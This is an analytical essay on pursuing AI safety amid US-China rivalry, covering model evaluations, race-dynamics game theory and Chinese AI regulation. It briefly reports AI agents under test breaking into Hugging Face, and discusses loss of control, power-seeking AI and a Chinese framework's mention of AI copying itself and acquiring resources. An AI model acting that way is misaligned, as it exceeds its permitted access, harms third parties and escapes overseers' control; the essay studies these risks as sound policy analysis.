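# How to pursue AI safety without worsening tension between the United States and China

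## What the problem is and the terms needed to discuss it

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power. AI safety is the work of keeping such systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their operators did not intend and cannot stop. Some of these harms would reach both countries wherever they began, so the two rivals have a reason to work together to prevent them. But safety work also reveals what AI systems can do and whose systems are weak, and a government can use that knowledge against the other side. Whether safety work lowers or raises tension depends a good deal on how people describe its goals, which projects they choose and what they do with the results.

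To help prevent biological attacks that use AI, a US government laboratory could write a secret test of how much a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, run it on American and Chinese models, and publish a ranking in which the Chinese models look worse. Officials could then quote the ranking to countries that are deciding whose AI to buy. Chinese developers could not rerun the test, so they would learn little about what to fix, and Beijing would probably see the test as a trade weapon. Alternatively, scientists from both countries could agree on a method that specifies which kinds of help count as dangerous, who should do the testing, and what result should hold back a release. Each country would write its own questions, keep them secret, and test its own models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes something close to this second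 approach. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wants the two countries to share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, including the discovery of new pathogens.

Operationalising a safety goal means turning a broad aim into specific tests, rules, research projects or agreements. Both versions of the story have the same aim, and all the trouble comes from how it is operationalised.

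The first version is invented, but officials have already used a safety evaluation in a similar way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In a statement on the website of NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's findings may be sound, but a Chinese reader would have trouble separating them from Lutnick's promotion of American AI.

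A test can be secret without being hostile. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests for biological and other weapons-related abilities involve information that bears on national security and could leak to a partner.

International relations scholars call what goes wrong in the first version a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, so both can end up less safe although neither meant any harm. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, as is often the case with AI testing. Sheehan notes that in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. He also expects leaders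 who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards to assume that it has dropped safety to go faster.

The concept only partly fits because it describes states that mainly want to be safe, while Sheehan himself describes two powers that each see AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. A government that wants the lead for its own sake will not change its behaviour much even if it has proof that the other side's tests are harmless.

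### The risks both countries share

The major risks are harms that would cross borders: loss of control of AI systems, AI-aided biological and cyber attacks, and AI-driven military escalation.

Loss of control means that a system acts in a way its operators did not intend and cannot stop. It crosses borders because software does. Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers around the world. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A state can reduce the danger from its own developers by regulating them, but it has no such power over a system that another country's developers fail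 to control.

Both the pathogen used in a biological attack and the AI model that helped create it can cross borders. Most Chinese AI companies publish their best models as open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. An attacker may live in one country, use a model from a second and release a disease in a third. A single state can still do a fair amount by restricting its own models, checking who orders synthetic DNA and keeping vaccines in stock. The last two measures help whichever model the attacker used.

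Cyber attack is probably the risk a state can do most to reduce by itself, since it can find and repair weak points in its own software before anyone exploits them. But attackers work from abroad, and their tools are improving quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability so far in two closed American models, meaning trained models that their developers keep to themselves.

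Military escalation by definition involves two sides. Either government can decide alone that its own commanders, rather than software, will authorise a strike, but it cannot ensure alone that the other side's systems will interpret a radar signal correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 2024 understanding between the two presidents on human control of nuclear weapons as a case where lowering the risk required collective action.

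So a state can reduce its own contribution to each of these risks, but it cannot eliminate any of them alone. People disagree about how much weight to give domestic action and how much to give its limits. Sheehan leans towards domestic action and expects the decisions with the greatest effect to come from inside the two countries, each acting on its own interests. Many other AI problems can be addressed by one country without the other's cooperation. For example, China's rules on labels for AI-generated content and on companion chatbots protect people in China whether or not Washington adopts similar rules.

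### Kinds of cooperation

Writers on this subject use "cooperation" loosely, and Bucknall and colleagues admit that scholars disagree about related terms too. Their own definitions are clear enough to adopt. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. In their example, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but undertook no joint project. Collaboration means that the parties pursue shared goals together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint research and testing exercise.

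The difference matters to rivals because they can coordinate without opening their laboratories or handing over data. In the biological example, the two countries would collaborate briefly to agree on a method, and then only coordinate. Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is a similar mixture in which each country improves safety for its own reasons and the two exchange limited information about threats and test methods.

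Allies can also work together to evaluate a rival's AI. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their measures was whether a model, given a known software flaw, can build a complete working attack on it. This is reasonable to test in a powerful model, but it also means that two allies are evaluating a competitor's product.

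Contacts between the two countries take place on two levels. Track I consists of talks between governments, such as the official AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Officials' statements in these talks commit their governments, or at least show their governments' positions.

Track II talks are discussions between scientists, former officials and other private individuals, who can try out ideas without binding anyone. Sheehan would use them for the less sensitive subjects.

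### How close the two countries' models are

The size of the American lead in AI affects how much each side thinks it can safely share or slow down. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months. Other estimates range from near parity to most of a year, largely because they measure different things.

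A lag in months measures how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The most fully documented figure of 2026 comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a method from exam marking that treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of many models to give each one a single ability score. Among earlier American models, GPT-5, then about eight months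 old, had the score closest to DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's published results imply a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen and CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. But PortBench has the same problem as the opening example, since no outsider can check it and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

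Independent estimates are mostly a little lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports researchers' estimates of three to six months.

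On cyber skills alone, UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware repeats Barry's number in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* but wrongly treats it as a measure of general intelligence. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the British and American test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

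Percentage gaps compare scores on the same day and can differ widely. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. A DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware quoted 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

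A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary of most of these figures, and small differences on public tests do not overturn it. But part of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the lag does not measure what China could do alone. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates in the Hindustan Times article that the gap could almost double without distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone deciding whether American companies can slow down without losing too much of their lead needs to know how large the gap would be if they did, which today's lag does not show.

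Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and related services to China. The US government designed them to protect its advantage in AI, and Bucknall and colleagues note that they have affected cooperation between the two governments.

### Who is responsible in Washington and in Beijing

In Washington, several bodies share the work. CAISI tests models, including Chinese ones. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, so CAISI is unlikely to look neutral to Beijing. The White House sets policy and takes part in decisions about individual models. In June 2026, the administration debated how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, given the safety and national security concerns, according to Axios. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing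 certain closed models for cyber risk, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, The Next Web reports. The security agencies treat China as an adversary. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described distillation by Chinese developers as aggressive and malicious, according to The Korea Times.

China has more binding rules than the United States, but it also has no single agency in charge of AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the compulsory registration and testing of AI models available to the public. Sheehan describes how this system began as a way to control what AI puts online and has since grown to cover content labels, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents, with technical standards written jointly by experts from companies, universities and government. The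 Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps set its standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research and research ethics, and the Foreign Ministry conducts talks with other governments. The nearest thing to a Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research institutes and universities that took shape in 2025, largely to represent China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. An American official who wanted to compare methods for testing biological risk could start there, but the association does not regulate anyone, so the official would need to interest the internet regulator before any shared method became a requirement for Chinese companies.

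## How competition between two developers lowers safety

A lead of a few months helps a careful developer because testing and safeguards take time. But the developer behind can use the same months to catch up, and both know it. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to cut safety effort for fear that the other will get ahead. They can make both careless even if both would prefer a slow and careful race.

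### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

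A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where the loss *e* represents enmity. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team does not care who wins safely when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen the safety level *s*. If the follower stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance of a safe outcome times what that outcome is worth to it. It could instead cut its own precautions until it overtakes the leader. Because it starts Δ behind, it would have to go just below *s* − Δ. A safe victory is worth 1, so *s* − Δ is also roughly what it can expect from overtaking. Staying behind is at least as good if

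*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no higher, because above that the follower would take the gamble. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader picks *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level *s* | Chance of disaster |
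|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, a leader that tried a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the follower could expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind. At a safety level of 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of Δ or *e* for the United States and China.

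Safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so either a larger lead or less enmity improves it. When enmity *e* is 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Keeping the lead at 0.2 and halving enmity has the same effect. Supporters of export controls and supporters of joint safety research can therefore both cite this formula. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

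The two policies can also conflict. If measures that widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.33. The paper gives every team the same enmity, *e*, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. If America leads, how cautious its developers can be therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, even if Americans worry little about a Chinese one.

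Both teams would gain from a binding promise to be fully safe if *e* is below 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the promise would raise the leader's expected result from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Rivals who don't yet know who will lead can average the two results, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) does with the same model. The average is 0.3 with the race and 0.75 with the promise. But at *e* = 1, the follower gets 0 either way and has no reason to sign.

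### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind will cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. If they are right, CAISI's published comparisons of American and Chinese models could do harm just by showing how close the race is.

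More teams usually mean more danger, because in a larger field somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. With capabilities between 0 and 1, *e* = 1 and no secrets, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a large race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports the general rule, since splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

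### Followers who gamble

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose again in every period. A state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy either the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by luck, so the state that is behind may catch up. A state that masters the technology completely can deploy it without danger.

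This changes the conclusion about leads. Armstrong and colleagues find that a tie is the worst case, because a developer with no lead (Δ = 0) has no room for precautions. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap. A follower that is far behind gives up, but one that is only somewhat behind may see a gamble as its best chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower cuts corners when it is both highly hostile and fairly close to the leader's level, and otherwise waits until it has caught up.

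A widening lead may therefore make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. Chinese developers are four to eight months behind and score close to American developers on many public tests, so they look more like a capable follower than one with no chance of catching up. Lower enmity is safer to pursue, since in this model it never raises the risk of disaster.

In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one example with *e* = 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful version as long as each use of it carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk. The effect matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway, and a large enough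 improvement still makes everyone safer.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that this bargain can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it does depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

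People who think a race is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A stag hunt is more hopeful because each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone.

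The same two countries can be in either game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage and plays much the same role as *e*. In the tables below, *W* = 0.6, a disaster is worth 0, and *d* is the chance that a race ends in one. The tables also assume that the countries are equally capable, that holding back is perfectly safe, and that a country racing alone always wins. The first number in each cell is the American result.

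If *d* is 15%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.34, 0.85 |
| **US races** | 0.85, 0.34 | 0.60, 0.60 |

If *d* is 50%, it is a stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| **US races** | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

A country that races while the other holds back gets 1 − *d*, and each country gets 1 − *W*/2 if both hold back. The game therefore becomes a stag hunt when *d* rises above *W*/2, which is 30% here. A government moves closer to that point if it comes to believe that racing is more dangerous (a higher *d*) or that losing would be less terrible (a lower *W*). At a danger of 15%, *W* would have to fall below 0.3. These payoffs assume that a lone racer always wins, which may make restraint look harder than it is. In *Are we Doomed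 to an AI Race?* racing only improves a country's chances of winning, and the improvement shrinks as technological uncertainty grows.

In the stag hunt, a government's best choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is the worse choice whatever a country expects. Stafford and colleagues calculated a similar result: when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, states avoid the riskier deployments if and only if they expect their rival to avoid them.

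To prevent a race, evidence about the danger has to convince both governments, and each has to know that the other is convinced. If Washington puts *d* at 50% and Beijing puts it at 15%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a race without a finish line. They study two profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (all-out racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the better of the two models gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

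If the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, all-out racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. A single rate summarises the danger of racing. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the middle range for the danger rate runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, it runs from 0.5 to 1.

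In this model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier, whereas Stafford and colleagues found that it can embolden states. When the risk is constant once AI has outpaced safety, greater commercial harm from a rival (a higher β) makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger, because firms that advance side by side then gain less from advancing. Such harm differs from enmity between states, but the result is a reason to doubt that lowering enmity helps in every setting.

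Fudenberg and Koh also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* on how information about a rival affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team sets its safety level once and cannot react to what its rival does afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only leads it to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other over time, which gives them a reason to show restraint, because a secret sprint would start a race once the other firm found out. But a firm that keeps its best models internal can build up a lead before its rival notices, so at moderate risk, restraint lasts only if each firm sees what the other has built soon enough. American and Chinese developers follow each other's releases and change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits them better, and secrecy is a bigger problem than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests.

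### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in the name of safety in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to build up a "healthy lead" so that it could give up part of it at the critical moment to do extra work on safety. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports his argument, and so does common sense, since a company that is a week ahead cannot delay a release by three months and stay ahead.

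But a leader may not use the time its lead gives it. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader considers slowing down to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up. This is worth doing if both firms will then be careful. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit and racing earns it 0.3448, so it races. The leader also keeps racing if safety is too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting. A lead therefore improves safety mainly when the leader trusts its rival to slow down too or thinks the danger is very high. A government that gains its lead through hostile measures may destroy that trust.

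The lead also has to last long enough for safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work. He concludes that nobody should put off safety research until powerful AI is almost ready.

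In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI leads vanish within months, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This overstates the case, because that figure compares scores on the same day, and the lag in months has been steadier. American companies have kept their lead by continuing to improve their systems. If they paused, the lead might shrink more slowly than the lag suggests, because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models and would slow down too.

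Finally, the leader must want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration wants this, because it has announced that it seeks dominance in AI and, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Some company leaders do seem to want more time. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

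Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on what China does while America pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack before America reached superintelligence. America would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. But they find it reasonable to worry, as he does, that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power for good.

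### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: it could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the winning AI.

The danger of losing is a weak reason not to race, because a country that stays out will certainly lose if the other one races. The argument holds only if China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as the three authors believe, and an American sprint could push it to start.

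Rendall and colleagues' argument about war goes further than the race models above. Stafford and colleagues count an unintended nuclear war among the possible disasters, but their model does not let either side attack the other to halt its progress. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt governments, particularly those losing ground, to let software decide on nuclear launches. Because officials cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, both sides could go into a war expecting to win. A government might also strike first if it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis.

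Rendall and colleagues admit that there are good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. Nobody has a credible figure for the risk, but it changes the case for a large lead. In the formula, a larger lead (Δ) only makes the leader safer, but a rival that can attack may become more dangerous as the leader nears superintelligence. Some writers hope to use this fear to keep the peace, by having each side threaten to sabotage the other's data centres.

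A race would probably raise the risk of losing control of AI by leaving less time for alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It would probably also take money and staff away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make joint work with China harder. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A review from the same year found no basis for great confidence either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

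The hardest case for them is a government that would accept almost any danger to avoid defeat. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who discuss the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. A government does not need extreme enmity to think this way. In the first payoff table above, racing is the better choice at a 15% risk of disaster, even though losing the race still leaves a country with a payoff of 0.4. When enmity (*e*) is 1 or higher, a follower gains nothing from a promise of mutual safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not model values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

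### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two competitors, each treated as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another such model, argues that this setup fits the race between America and China reasonably well but acknowledges that companies and smaller states also take part. American companies also race one another, so even if Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, OpenAI would still worry about Anthropic unless the agreement bound both companies.

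Many of the models also have a finish line, and the first developer to cross it gains a decisive advantage. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, not a specific weapon. If several countries can prosper from AI at once, a country loses less by coming second, and both *e* and the temptation to gamble are smaller than in the race models. Military AI may be different, because one side could gain much more from an advantage there and the other could lose much more.

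*Racing to the Precipice* also simplifies by assuming that every increase in caution reduces speed by an equal amount. Abiri argues that good rules often help companies innovate, because uncertainty about liability holds them back. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, so it is suggestive at best for AI. But if some precautions help a developer innovate enough to make up for the time they take, it can adopt them without falling behind its rival.

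The models also tend to fix how fast safety knowledge grows. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it grows at the same rate for both sides, whatever they spend on it. But governments can fund more safety research and choose whether to share the results with their rival. Sharing changes neither Δ nor *e* in the formula, so it appears to achieve nothing. In practice, it could make the rival's system less likely to fail, which would benefit both countries because a disaster would hit both.

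## How China's government, scientists and companies understand AI safety

Safety research that American scientists share with China will help prevent disasters only if Chinese developers use it. That depends partly on what people in China take AI safety to mean. Officials, scientists and companies there do not all mean the same thing by it, and the Chinese word for safety makes these differences harder for foreigners to see.

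### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, the protection of systems from attackers. It also covers "content security", which includes keeping politically sensitive material offline. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates the word as "safety/security" when its meaning is unclear from context.

Translations of *anquan* can mislead in either direction. For years, leaders of the Chinese Communist Party promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concludes from the context that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, although the phrase sounds like a promise to prevent loss of control. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy every five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Here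 the word probably meant something close to safety in the English sense, rather than more censorship. The call appears in a passage on disasters and public emergencies, after food safety, drug safety and biosafety, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses the word "safety" broadly. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In the official English version, the chapter on "AI safety risks" includes the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. An American official who proposed talks on AI safety risks might therefore find that Chinese officials want to discuss export controls.

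The term "loss of control" is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. In ordinary Chinese, it can mean that a machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. Two delegations could agree to prevent loss of control while one meant a malfunctioning AI agent and the other meant a superintelligence.

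### Binding rules, mostly on content

China's first binding AI rules governed online content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces them to a March 2022 regulation by the Cyberspace Administration of China on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show each user. The regulation required platforms to give users more control over personalised recommendations and to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. It also created a compulsory register of algorithms. A second regulation, from January 2023, covered deepfakes and required labels on AI-generated content.

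After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC proposed in April 2023 to require developers of generative AI to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were milder. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. When CAC teams audited models, they focused on whether the models answered politically sensitive questions acceptably.

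Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in this history, in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to help companies grow when they feel behind. If that is right, American measures that make China's leaders feel behind could also weaken Chinese regulation. But most of the regulation in this history concerned content and the power of big companies, so the pattern may not hold for rules on dangerous capabilities.

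Later rules dealt with more kinds of harm. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a CAC proposal for companion chatbots that would require providers to step in when users showed extreme distress, remind users to take a break after two hours, and uphold core socialist values.

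A September 2025 guideline on AI emergencies focuses more on prohibited content and data leaks than on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's Chinese AI regulation, providers must report serious incidents, including grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks, to the authorities at once if, for example, they affect more than 10,000 users or happen five times within 24 hours. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, notes that the guideline mentions the risks of the most advanced AI only briefly. The newsletter adds that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no legal requirements.

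Enforcement followed the same pattern. Mondaq found that local penalties in 2025 were mostly for harmful content or failure to register. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that labelling and new rules for particular sectors drove more intense enforcement in 2026. Chinese developers therefore have detailed duties about what their models may say, but much vaguer ones about whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

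Still, the content rules gave the CAC experience with AI companies and the power to hold back a product. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts that in 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months until the rules on generative AI were ready. The CAC could use the same power if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

### How loss of control entered official policy

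In 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that AI should always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. This made it the position of the top leadership, but the initiative placed no requirements on companies.

TC260 covers the risk of losing control of AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. In the first version, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme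 situations, and human authority over final decisions (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

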